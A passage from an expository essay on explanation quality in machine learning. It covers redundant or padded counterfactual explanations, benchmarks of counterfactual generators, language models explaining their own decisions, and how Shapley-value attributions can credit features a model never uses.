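An element can also be idle because it makes no difference to anything the recipient might do. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, model explanation as a conversation in which a speaker chooses a message to help a listener make a decision. Let U(m) be the payoff that the listener can expect if he hears message m and acts on it. They measure redundancy with the term

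U(m) − max U(m′), where m′ ranges over the other messages the speaker could have sent.

The larger this difference, the less redundant the message. This difference is also the most extra effort m could take, compared with the best alternative, and still be worth sending.

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Both the thatch and the drought were necessary for the fire. Bob, a neighbor, asks why the house caught fire because he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because it was thatched" is enough to make him replace it. "Because it was thatched and there was a drought" leads to the same choice, so mentioning the drought adds nothing for Bob and the longer answer is redundant. But the longer answer is irreducible as a sufficient reason, since neither factor alone guarantees a fire.

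Another example has the opposite result. Bob's milk is gone, and he knows that at least one of his two roommates, Charlie and Dana, drank it. Either could have emptied the carton alone, but both drank from it. As a sufficient reason, "Charlie drank it" is complete, and adding Dana makes it reducible. But Bob needs both names because he wants to speak to everyone responsible. If he considers the three possibilities equally likely and breaks ties at random, the payoffs in the paper give U = 1 for naming both and 0.5 for naming one. Harding and colleagues conclude that better explanations need not be minimal. As a counterfactual, though, naming both is irreducible, because Bob would still have his milk only if neither had touched it.

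Redundancy in this sense also depends on what the listener already believes. If Dana usually takes Bob's food and Charlie rarely does, Bob will assume that Dana was involved, so naming only Charlie tells him nearly everything. The same bank letter could be padded for one applicant and not for another.

Their model also gives a reason why a true but padded letter misleads. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and asks their friend Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to mention only one cause, and says "because you were late". Bob already knew he was late, but he trusts Alice to choose the most useful answer, so he can infer that the birthday wasn't part of it, since she would otherwise have mentioned it. An applicant who trusts her bank in the same way will infer from the mention of a telephone that she needs one. Harding and colleagues assume a fully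 cooperative speaker, but a bank with something to sell may not be fully cooperative.

#### An experiment with one to five features

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. They compare real readers with an ideal one, who knows all the relevant statistics and always makes the best choice. They prove that the ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation if she can already see the model's inputs and prediction, because the explanation is calculated from them. By that standard every explanation is redundant, and the case for giving one depends on the limitations of real readers.

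In one experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. They trained two language models, one on toxic online comments and one on non-toxic comments, and randomly assigned one of them to each test text. The task was to judge whether the assigned model had been trained on toxic comments, given the text, the model's continuation of it, and between one and five "features". These features were patterns of activity inside the model, each with a short description, rather than inputs such as income.

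For the ideal reader, the value of the features by themselves rose up to the third feature, where it was within about 4% of the most that anyone could gain from all the available information. The fourth and fifth features added almost nothing.

Guo and colleagues then simulated a real reader with another language model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy, compared with having no features, changed as follows:

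| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The simulated reader continued to improve slightly after the ideal reader had stopped. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated reader failed to extract all the information from the features it saw. If human readers are similar, some repetition could help them, and an auditor who removed everything redundant in theory might make an explanation worse. But the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people behave this way.

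Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older studies with human participants, but neither study varied the number of features. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 0.10, showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08, and highlighting random words raised it by 0.07. The 95% intervals for all three overlap. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01.

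Participants did better with the random highlights, even though these contained no information about how the model worked. A provider could therefore test a padded explanation, find that it improved people's performance, and still have no evidence that the added elements were informative.

### When a longer explanation is better

A provider can have honest reasons to say more than an irreducible explanation would, but the extra content needs to be both clearly labelled and worth reading. A label keeps people from mistaking the addition for a requirement, but reading it may still waste their attention. For example, "Had you earned 5,000 more and had a telephone, which would have made no difference" is honest, but the mention of the telephone is of no use to most applicants.

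#### A margin in case the model changes

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a loan applicant who is told to save a certain amount and does so, but a slightly retrained model then rejects the improved application. One way to guard against this is to recommend a larger change, which leaves what *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) calls a "safety buffer".

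Counterfactuals can fail when the model changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for neural networks trained on four datasets, then tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. The eight kinds of alteration included retraining on resampled data and making small random changes to the network's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, the method of Wachter and colleagues, which seeks the smallest change to the input, produced counterfactuals that remained valid 96% of the time after small parameter changes, but only 50% of the time after the network was retrained on the same data from a new random starting point.

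RobX, a method that moves each counterfactual towards a real case where the model's output is stable, did much better. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals survived every kind of alteration on every dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba ran it with a moderate and a strict stability threshold, and the two were equally robust. But on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, the strict threshold required changes about 43% larger on average, so some of the change added no robustness against the alterations they tried. Large changes alone didn't guarantee robustness either. A simple method that moves applicants to the nearest approved case required changes as large as the robust methods did, but on three of the four datasets its counterfactuals were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to survive.

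If the refused applicant's bank recommends 7,000 more in income instead of 5,000, the letter is still irreducible, and the extra 2,000 is overshoot. If the bank instead adds a margin by telling her to earn 5,000 more and also pay off 4,000 of debt, the letter is no longer irreducible, because the raise alone would have been enough under the current model. In both cases, the bank can meet the objection by labeling the margin: "5,000 more would have been enough this year. We suggest 7,000 because we update our model annually." She can then decide whether the extra margin is worth the effort. An auditor could also ask the bank for evidence that the margin protects her, which retraining tests like these can supply.

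#### Several routes to approval

The applicant could have got the loan by earning 5,000 more or by paying off 10,000 of debt. Telling her both is more useful than telling her one, especially if she has no prospect of a raise. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers research that extends this idea to models that change, including "counterfactual plans", which are sets of actions with a probabilistic guarantee that they will remain valid after the model is retrained.

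When either of two changes would have been enough, "Had you earned 5,000 more *and* paid off 10,000" is reducible, while "*or*" gives the applicant two irreducible explanations. The explanation therefore only needs the label "either of these would have been enough". That label doesn't settle how many routes to list. The German credit data showed that one decision can have dozens, which is more than people would want in a letter.

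#### Side effects of following the advice

If the applicant gets her raise of 5,000 by moving to a new employer, her years in the current job fall from two to zero. Her score becomes 70 − 12 + 0 = 58, and the bank refuses her again. With a new employer she would need a raise of 6,000, since 72 − 12 + 0 = 60.

A letter that said "had you earned 6,000 more and just started a new job, we would have approved the loan" would be valid but reducible. With the extra income alone the applicant would score 62, so the job change isn't needed for approval and even counts against her. But she badly needs to know about it. The irreducible letter, which mentions only a raise of 5,000, could lead her to change jobs to get that raise and still be refused, even though the model hasn't changed. This seems the strongest argument for longer explanations. The letter only has to present the job change as a consequence: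 "If you change employer, you will need 6,000 more instead of 5,000, because we count years in your current job."

#### Ranges instead of exact values

A sufficient reason normally cites the applicant's exact values, so it applies to very few other people. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, keep the same features but replace each value with a range that is as wide as it can be while still guaranteeing the same decision.

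Their example is a model that predicts a student's grade. The final score is the higher of the optional project mark and a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). All marks are out of 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student who scores 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project gets a B. "Quiz 5 and project 8" is an irreducible sufficient reason, because even full marks in the exam and homework would raise the average only to 8.5. The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6, and project between 7 and 8.8".

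Giving ranges passes the test of irreducibility, since it adds no features and the student still can't drop either of the two. It needs no warning label, because the ranges don't present anything unnecessary as a requirement. Ranges also help with the problem that Günther and colleagues identified. If marks or incomes are continuous, a random sample will almost never contain someone with exactly the cited values, so a complicated model could match the reason at those values and do anything elsewhere. A range covers a whole region, like an anchor with a share of 100%.

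Izza and colleagues report that widening the ranges takes little more computation than finding the original reason, and *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to widen them. The provider must still choose which feature the program widens first, because the order affects the ranges. The refused applicant has an income of 30,000 and debt of 12,000, which guarantee refusal if the bank counts at most ten years in a job. Widening income first gives "income below 31,000 and debt of at least 12,000", while widening debt first gives "income of at most 30,000 and debt above 10,000". Both are correct, but they give slightly different impressions of what led to the refusal.

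#### Reasons that also fix the score

An irreducible reason guarantees the decision but doesn't show how close it was. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a model's confidence can differ greatly between two cases that fit the same reason. In the bank's model, "income 30,000 and debt 12,000" guarantees a refusal, but the score can range from 48 for someone new in the job to 58 for someone with ten years in it. Adding "two years in the job" fixes the score at 50.

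If a loan applicant's income and debt are enough to guarantee a refusal, her two years in the job can be left out of an explanation of the refusal, but not out of one that has to guarantee her score. An applicant deciding whether to try again next year would probably want to know how far her score fell short. A label should therefore state what each part of the explanation is for: "Your income and debt were enough for us to refuse the loan. Your two years in the job put your score at 50, and you needed 60."

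## Unnecessary changes in counterfactual explanations

A bank can label a safety margin or a warning that it adds to its letter, but it can't label a change that its software left in by accident, because it doesn't know the change is unnecessary. Such changes can enter at several stages of generating a counterfactual, and some programs leave them in nearly every explanation.

### How a counterfactual generator works

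Most generators search for a candidate, an altered version of the applicant, that the model would approve. They need a starting point, a way to move from one candidate to the next, and a check that the model's decision has changed. They usually also have a penalty that keeps the candidate close to the applicant.

Wachter and colleagues combined these aims into one quantity to minimise. Write x for the applicant, c for the candidate, f(c) for the model's output and y for the output she wants. The program looks for the c with the smallest value of

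loss(f(c), y) + distance(c, x)

The loss is large when the model's output is far from the desired one, and the distance grows as the candidate becomes less like the applicant. The program calculates which small changes to c would lower the total, makes them, and repeats.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) extended this method in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* with a program called DiCE, which can give the applicant several counterfactuals at once. DiCE starts from random candidates and adjusts them for up to 5,000 steps, or until the total stabilizes and the model's output is an approval. It also favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. Mothilal and colleagues warn that diverse counterfactuals may change many features, and they use the distance penalty to limit this.

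DiCE's total does not include the number of features changed. Each feature would add 0 to that count if unchanged and 1 if changed, however far it moved, so small adjustments would not show the program which direction to search in. DiCE instead tries to remove unnecessary changes after the search.

Suppose the refused applicant's bank uses a program like this. She earns 30,000, owes 12,000, has spent two years in her job and has no telephone. The random starting candidate earns 41,000, owes 7,000, has spent five years in the job and has a telephone. Its score is 82 − 7 + 5 = 80, above the threshold of 60, so the program can move it closer to the applicant. The program stops at an income of 34,000, a debt of 11,000, three years in the job and a telephone, which scores exactly 60. The bank writes: "Had you earned 4,000 more, owed 1,000 less, spent one more year in your job and had a telephone,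 we would have approved the loan."

The telephone is padding. The other three changes are all necessary at these values, although a raise of 5,000 alone would also have been enough. If each thousand, each year and the telephone count as one unit of distance, this candidate is 7 units from the applicant, while the raise alone is only 5. A perfect search would have found the raise, but this one stopped too soon.

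Rounding can also leave the telephone in the explanation. During its search, DiCE represents each possible answer to a yes-or-no question by a number between 0 and 1, and at the end it picks the answer with the higher number. If the number for "has a telephone" has only fallen from 1 to 0.6 when the search stops, the explanation will still include a telephone.

### Other ways surplus changes get in

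Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, compared eleven generators, some of which work quite differently from DiCE.

One of them, FACE, returns a real person from the dataset whom the model approves. This guarantees that the combination of values can occur, but the explanation then includes every difference between that person and the applicant. Suppose the nearest suitable person earns 36,000, owes 10,000, has spent two years in the job, has a telephone, and has one more dependant than the applicant. This person scores 64. The explanation would list four changes, but the extra income alone would have brought the applicant to 62. Removing the other three would shorten the letter but lose the guarantee, since perhaps nobody in the data earns 36,000 and matches her in everything else.

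Growing Spheres draws random points at increasing distances from the applicant until the model approves one. A random point usually differs from her in most features, so a program that stops at the first valid point will probably return many changes she doesn't need.

REVISE and CLUE use a neural network that compresses each person's features into a few numbers and can approximately reconstruct the features from them. The programs search among the compressed versions and then reconstruct the result. Features can change because the reconstruction is inexact, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say this is probably why these two programs change so many.

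Finally, someone can add a change after the program has finished. The spam explanations that Greene and colleagues describe arise this way, because the provider adds to an existing explanation.

#### When an appended change makes the explanation false

In a linear model, it is easy to work out whether an appended change is safe. Let t be the number of points the applicant needs, D the number that the original changes add, and d the number that the appended change adds. The longer explanation is valid exactly when

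D + d ≥ t

The original explanation was valid, so D is at least t. It therefore stays valid if an appended change adds points, has no effect, or subtracts at most D − t points. For the short letter about earning 5,000 more, D and t are both 10, so the bank can't append a change that subtracts points. It can append getting a telephone, which adds 0 points, but not changing employer, which would reset her two years in the job to zero and subtract 2 points.

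In a non-linear model, d isn't a fixed number, because the effect of a change can depend on the other features. The lender in the earlier example requires a bank account and matching regions for the home and card addresses. If an applicant lacks only the account and the lender appends "and had your card at an address in the other region", the explanation becomes false because the addresses would no longer match. Also appending a home move to that region would make it true again.

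A provider can check whether a counterfactual explanation is still valid after adding an unnecessary change by running its own model once on the altered case. A provider that pads on purpose can therefore easily avoid giving false explanations, so requiring explanations to be valid won't stop the padding.

### DiCE's sparsity step

Researchers call an explanation sparse if it changes few features. After its search, DiCE can make its counterfactuals sparser by resetting numerical features to the applicant's own values, one after another, as long as the model still gives the new decision.

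It considers only features that have changed by less than a threshold. For each feature, Mothilal and colleagues measure how far values in the data lie from the median. They set the threshold to either the median of those distances or the 10th percentile of the nonzero distances, whichever is smaller. The 10th percentile will often be very small, so the step mostly removes small changes left over from the search.

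In the letter with four changes, the step could test undoing the extra year in the job if one year is below the threshold. The score would fall to 59, so the year has to stay. But the step would never test undoing the telephone, because having a telephone is not a numerical feature, so the one unnecessary change would remain in the letter.

This restriction matters a lot for some data. In the German credit data, 15 of the 20 features are categorical, meaning they take labels instead of numbers. COMPAS is a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. In the version that Mothilal and colleagues used, four of the five features are categorical, so the step could remove only one feature, the number of previous offences.

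The sparsity step can also leave large unnecessary changes in place. One of the published examples concerns a single woman of 22 who works 45 hours a week in a service job and, according to the model, earns at most $50,000. In one of DiCE's counterfactuals for an income above $50,000, even after the sparsity step, she is 47, married and works 33 hours a week in a white-collar job. It is hard to see why she would need to work less to earn more. The paper doesn't report whether the prediction depended on her hours, but a cut of 12 hours may well have been too large for the step to consider.

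DiCE separately guards against overshoot, where a needed change is larger than it has to be. Some loss functions keep rewarding a candidate for a higher predicted probability of approval until that probability reaches 1, which pushes the candidate far past the threshold. DiCE uses a loss function that stops rewarding increases slightly beyond the threshold. This limits the size of the changes but doesn't show which of them are unnecessary.

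A provider can also use separate software to remove unnecessary changes. *xai-cola* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes the output of most generators as "often highly redundant" and presents a library that shortens counterfactuals from any generator while keeping them valid. In the best case in its experiments, the library cut the number of changed features by 50%, which shows that some generators make many unnecessary changes.

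### Eight explanations for one applicant

Goethals and colleagues give an example in which readers can see surplus changes without access to the model. They took one applicant from the Australian Credit dataset whom a model had refused, and listed the counterfactuals that different programs returned. GeCo found none. The other programs returned eight, four of them from NICE, which can optimize for sparsity, closeness to the applicant ("prox"), plausibility ("plaus") or none of these.

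| Program | Changes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | Bank account 0 → 1 | 1 |
| DiCE | Other investments 0 → 24 | 1 |
| CBR | Bank account 0 → 1, residence time 22 → 0.25 | 2 |
| NICE (sparse) | Residence time 22 → 0, job status 6 → 10, employment time 7 → 1, savings account 125 → 136 | 4 |
| NICE (prox) | The same four, and age 16 → 34 | 5 |
| NICE (plaus) | Age 16 → 34, residence time 22 → 0, home status 1 → 3, occupation 2 → 3, employment time 7 → 1, housing expense 1 → 2, savings account 125 → 136 | 7 |
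| NICE (none) | The same seven, and job status 6 → 10 | 8 |
| WIT | All 14 features, including bank account 0 → 1 | 14 |

Some of the values are evidently codes or otherwise not in everyday units, since WIT changes the applicant's age to 278.

According to SEDC, the applicant would have got the credit with a bank account and no other change. CBR adds a much shorter time at the current address, which is padding because the bank account was enough. WIT also includes the bank account, so its other 13 changes are unnecessary. NICE (prox) and NICE (none) contain all four changes from NICE (sparse), with the same new values, so any further changes they make are unnecessary too.

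These conclusions assume that all eight explanations are valid for the same model. Goethals and colleagues present them as explanations of the same refusal, but their table doesn't show the model's decision for each altered applicant. If SEDC's explanation were invalid, it wouldn't support any conclusion about CBR or WIT.

In general, an explanation is padded if it strictly contains another valid explanation of the same decision. This follows from the definition of irreducibility, since the shorter explanation reverses the decision with a proper subset of the longer one's changes. Anyone who has both explanations can check for containment by comparing them, without querying the model.

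Both the features and their new values have to match. DiCE changes only "other investments", which WIT also changes, but DiCE raises it to 24 and WIT raises it only to 6.5. DiCE's answer doesn't show that 6.5 would have been enough.

The rule can show that an explanation is padded, but not that it is irreducible. SEDC and DiCE each report a single change, so their explanations are irreducible if they are valid. The explanations from NICE (sparse) and NICE (plaus) contain none of the other explanations, but might still include unnecessary changes that no other program left out.

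It can also be unclear which changes are unnecessary. NICE (plaus) shows that the applicant could leave out the change of job status from NICE (none). NICE (sparse) shows that the applicant could instead leave out the changes to age, home status, occupation and housing expense. But leaving out all five might not work, because the new job status might make up for the absence of the other four changes.

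Goethals and colleagues use the table to make a different point, that a provider could get any of the 14 features into the explanation by switching programs. This is true only because WIT changes sex, time at bank, liability and account reference, which no other program changes. If a regulator banned the four explanations that the containment rule identifies as padded, the provider could no longer cite those features, but it could still cite any of the other ten by choosing among the remaining four explanations.

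### How often generators leave in surplus changes

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured what they call redundancy. For each counterfactual, they reset one changed feature at a time to its original value and counted how many of these resets left the new decision in place. They tested three datasets: Adult, which is about predicting high incomes; Give Me Some Credit, about financial distress; and COMPAS. After processing, these had 20, 11 and 8 features. The average counts for a neural network were:

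| Generator | Adult | Give Me Some Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.77 | 6.64 | 0.97 |
| Wachter | 4.45 | 6.56 | 1.77 |
| FACE (nearest-neighbour version) | 5.11 | 9.00 | 3.83 |
| CLUE | 8.05 | 9.39 | 4.06 |
| REVISE | 8.65 | 9.50 | 3.29 |

DiCE's explanations for Adult had an average of 0.53 changes that could be undone on their own. Since the count is always a whole number, at most 53% of these explanations had such a change. With FACE, CLUE or REVISE, an applicant in Give Me Some Credit could on average have ignored any one of nine or more changes.

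"Any one of" means that the count includes each change the applicant could ignore while making all the others. A letter that asks for 5,000 more income and 10,000 less debt scores 2 because either change is enough without the other, but the applicant can ignore only one of them. Two unnecessary changes score 0 if the applicant could ignore both together but neither alone, as with the two addresses. The researchers note that they didn't try every subset.

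One method, AR-LIME, had a redundancy of zero on all three datasets. This score is less impressive because AR-LIME often failed to change the decision. It found a valid counterfactual in only 28% of cases on Adult, 7% on Give Me Some Credit and 53% on COMPAS, while DiCE found one every time.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets. They trained a collection of small decision trees and a small neural network on each dataset. They compared three counterfactual generators with an exact method that always finds an irreducible set of features when the new values can be chosen freely. The exact method's sets had about two features on average for both kinds of model.

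For every valid counterfactual, Ignatiev and colleagues also calculated a sufficient reason for the new decision. Sometimes this reason omitted a feature that the counterfactual had changed. The change was then unnecessary, because the new decision holds whatever value that feature takes, including its original one. They report these omissions to assess how well each counterfactual generalises to other cases, but the same figures also show how many counterfactuals were reducible.

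| Generator | Features changed, trees | Features changed, network | Shown to be reducible, trees | Shown to be reducible, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Wachter | 20.6 | 20.1 | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The true shares of reducible explanations could be higher, because this method detects an unnecessary change only if the feature could take any value without affecting the decision, even though a change is unnecessary whenever restoring the original value would leave the decision the same. The setup also helped DiCE avoid unnecessary changes. Its sparsity step was on and could consider every feature, since all were numerical, and for decisions with more than two possible outcomes, the researchers kept the answer that changed the fewest features. Even so, over a fifth of its explanations for the tree models contained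 at least one unnecessary change, and in those explanations an average of 43% of the changes were unnecessary. However, the researchers ran DiCE in its random mode, which, as Hinns and colleagues remark, "only weakly optimises for sparsity".

The clearest case is the promoters dataset, which has 58 features. The tree model uses only one of them, so changing any other feature cannot affect the prediction. DiCE changed 1.44 features on average, and the Wachter method changed 40.7.

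Wachter can have high figures because it is only guaranteed to avoid needless changes if the program finds the smallest total change. The version that Ignatiev and colleagues ran starts from a real case that already has the desired outcome, and aims for a probability of 1 instead of just crossing the threshold. Any feature that doesn't return exactly to its original value counts as changed. They warn against treating their results as a general ranking, partly because this method was never designed to minimise the number of changes.

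Growing Spheres did far better here than in the older benchmark, at least on the tree models. The datasets and models were different, and the program now included a step to make its answers sparser. For the neural networks, it still changed nearly ten features on average, about five times as many as the exact method, but only 6.1% of its explanations were demonstrably reducible. Perhaps it often combines many small changes that are all necessary at their reported values, even though one or two larger changes would have been enough.

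The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to padding. On the twonorm dataset, DiCE's counterfactuals for the tree model changed 2.65 features on average, while the exact method's irreducible sets averaged 3.46, because an irreducible set is not always the shortest. Yet benchmarks tend to report the number of changes. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 generators on 18 datasets, mainly by validity, distance from the original case, the fraction of features changed, and plausibility. A bank choosing software by these scores would learn which programs change few features, but not which of them make unnecessary changes.

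### Language models that explain their own decisions

People can also ask a large language model to make a decision and then ask what would have changed it. The model writes the counterfactual itself, without a separate search program or a validity check.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on whether they could do this accurately. The difficulty with ordinary text is that nobody can list every possible input, so nobody knows what the smallest sufficient change would have been. The researchers therefore built three small datasets with two to four features each, covering every combination of the values they allowed:

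- Income: age and education, with 1,920 combinations. The model predicts whether the person earns over $50,000.
- House prices: area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 combinations. The model predicts whether the price is over $1,500,000.
- Heart disease: age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 combinations. The model predicts whether the person has the disease.

They turned each combination into a sentence and asked the model for a prediction, which gave them a complete map of its decisions. They then asked the model to alter each case so that it would have made the opposite prediction. To check validity, they submitted the altered case in a new conversation that didn't include the model's earlier answer. To check the size of the change, they used the map to find the case nearest to the original with the opposite prediction. The "excess distance" is how much further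 the altered case is from the original than this nearest case is, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset.

When the prompt didn't mention the size of the change, the models' counterfactuals were usually valid but much too large. OpenAI's o3 gave only valid counterfactuals on all three datasets, but their mean excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. On a dataset with four features, an excess of 0.50 is equivalent to moving two features across their whole range unnecessarily. Averaged over all seven models and three datasets, only 2.89% of the answers made the smallest possible change.

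When o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1,500,000, in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That is a safe way to get a high prediction, but it reveals very little about where the threshold lies. Some of these changes were probably unnecessary and others too large, but excess distance counts both together. Since the map contains the model's prediction for every possible house, one could separate them by looking up the prediction for each smaller set of changes.

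To reduce unnecessary changes, Mayne and colleagues asked the models for the smallest change and explained in the prompt how they would measure size. On the income data, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30%, because the models now made changes so small that their predictions usually stayed the same. The share of exactly minimal answers rose, but only to 14.9%. For o3, validity fell to around 40%, although its valid answers were close to minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02.

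This could be worse for an applicant than padding, because the bank would refuse her again even after she made every change listed in an invalid letter. A padded letter lists more changes than she needs, but she gets the loan if she makes them all.

The researchers checked whether the models were inconsistent from one conversation to the next. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording. Trying 20 versions of the request for a counterfactual also made little difference, so phrasing did not explain the failures.

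*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) uses ordinary text, for which no complete map is available. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. Each model then edited the text to reverse its own answer. To check whether the edits were in the right places, the researchers calculated the share that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

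For the smallest models, 26% to 34% of edits fell within the evidence, depending on the task and the model family. For the largest, 50% to 59% did, so even these models made 41% to 50% of their edits outside it. The largest models' edits also reversed the models' own answers much more often, in 87% to 94% of cases, compared with only 4% for the smallest Llama model on the film reviews.

The model may have relied on a word outside the marked evidence that the annotators considered unimportant, in which case changing it was necessary and not padding. Some edits to the marked evidence can also be superfluous. If a review calls a film "dull" and "predictable", both words are evidence that it is negative, but changing one might be enough to reverse the model's answer. Finding out which edits were necessary would require undoing each one and running the model again, which Kalyvas and colleagues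 did not do.

Their results also show that a prompt can make an explanation look better without making it more accurate. In one version of the experiment, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. This version had the highest share of edits inside the evidence in 15 of 20 settings, but it often lowered validity. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the share rose from 0.54 to 0.60, while validity, the proportion of edited reviews that reversed the model's answer, fell from 94% to 83%.

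The newest models in either study are from April 2025, and later ones may well do better. In the second study, the share of answers reversed rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but the share of edits inside the evidence rose by only about 3 points. If that pattern continues, larger models will reliably reverse their own decisions well before they stop making edits that no annotator would consider relevant.

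## Uninformative entries in feature attributions

An auditor can test a change in a counterfactual by undoing it and checking whether the new decision still holds, but no comparable test works for a row in a feature attribution. In the refused applicant's table, the contributions of income (−16), years in the job (−4) and debt (−2) add up to −22, the gap between her score and the average. If the bank deletes any of the three rows, the others no longer add up to the gap. It can delete only rows with a contribution of zero without changing the total, so by that standard every other row is necessary, even one that lists a nonzero contribution for a feature the model ignores.

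Instead of testing for irreducibility, we can ask whether the model uses the feature and whether the feature is relevant to this decision. The model uses a feature if changing it would change the output in at least one case. A feature is relevant to this decision if it appears in at least one irreducible sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of the applicant's own values that guarantees the result.

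A model can use a feature that is irrelevant to a particular decision. The bank's model uses years in the job, but if the bank counts at most ten years, her income and debt together are the only irreducible reason for the refusal. Her two years in the job are then irrelevant to the refusal, although they account for 4 of the 22 points. A feature that the model never uses can't belong to an irreducible reason, because the reason would work just as well without it.

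A developer looking for errors mostly wants to know what the model uses. The applicant asked why the bank refused her, so she needs to know what was relevant.

### How the Shapley value divides a score

SHAP scores are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide what a group earns among its members. Write N for the set of all n features, and v(S) for the output one would expect from the model knowing only the applicant's values for the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is

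φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output from revealing feature i after the features in S. The formula therefore averages this change over all the orders.

A feature gets a score of zero if learning it never changes v, whatever one already knows. A feature the model doesn't use may still get a nonzero score, because v depends on how one fills in the features outside S. Independent filling (also called "interventional" or "marginal") draws their values from the whole population, regardless of what one knows about the applicant. Conditional filling (also called "observational") draws them only from people who share her known values.

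Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but approximated it with independent filling, which is easier to compute. They argue that independent filling was the right choice and that attempts to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

### Credit for a copy the model never reads

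Their example is a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. The second feature is always an exact copy of the first, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Expected output, independent filling | Expected output, conditional filling |
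|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent filling, revealing x1 raises the expected output by 0.5 in either order and revealing x2 never changes it, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional filling, the feature revealed first raises the expected output by 0.5 because it determines the value of the other, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore scores 0.25, and x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

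More copies make this worse. With m unused copies, conditional filling gives the whole 0.5 to whichever of the m + 1 features comes first in a given order. Each comes first equally often, so each gets 0.5/(m + 1) on average. With four copies, all five rows show 0.1, and four fifths of the credit goes to features the model doesn't use.

The features don't have to be exact copies. Suppose applicants without a telephone earn 34,000 on average, compared with 38,000 for all applicants, and the bank's features are otherwise unrelated. Learning only that the applicant has no telephone lowers her expected score by 8 points, from the average of 72 to 64. If her income is already known, learning this doesn't change her expected score. Conditional filling therefore gives the telephone −4, the average of −8 and 0, and income's attribution shrinks from −16 to −12. The total is still −22, but the telephone,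 which has a weight of zero in the model, now has the same attribution as her years in the job.

### Whether the score describes the model or the data

A row that gave the telephone −4 would be false under independent filling but correct under conditional filling, which answers a different question. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), independent filling shows how the prediction would change if one forced a feature to take a baseline value, whereas conditional filling shows how the expected prediction changes when one observes the feature. Learning that someone has no telephone lowers the score one should expect for her. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, quotes an earlier paper that describes the choice as being "true to the model or true to the data".

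Researchers disagree about whether credit for unused features is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate over "indirect influence". Some want an attribution to include influence that reaches the model through other features, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use. There is a reasonable case for including indirect influence when checking for discrimination. If a lender's model gives gender no weight but relies on a closely related feature, independent filling gives gender zero credit, while conditional filling can reveal the connection.

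Each choice has a drawback. Conditional filling requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to get right. Independent filling runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 in the example with the copy. That did no harm there, but a more complicated model could give almost any output for such cases.

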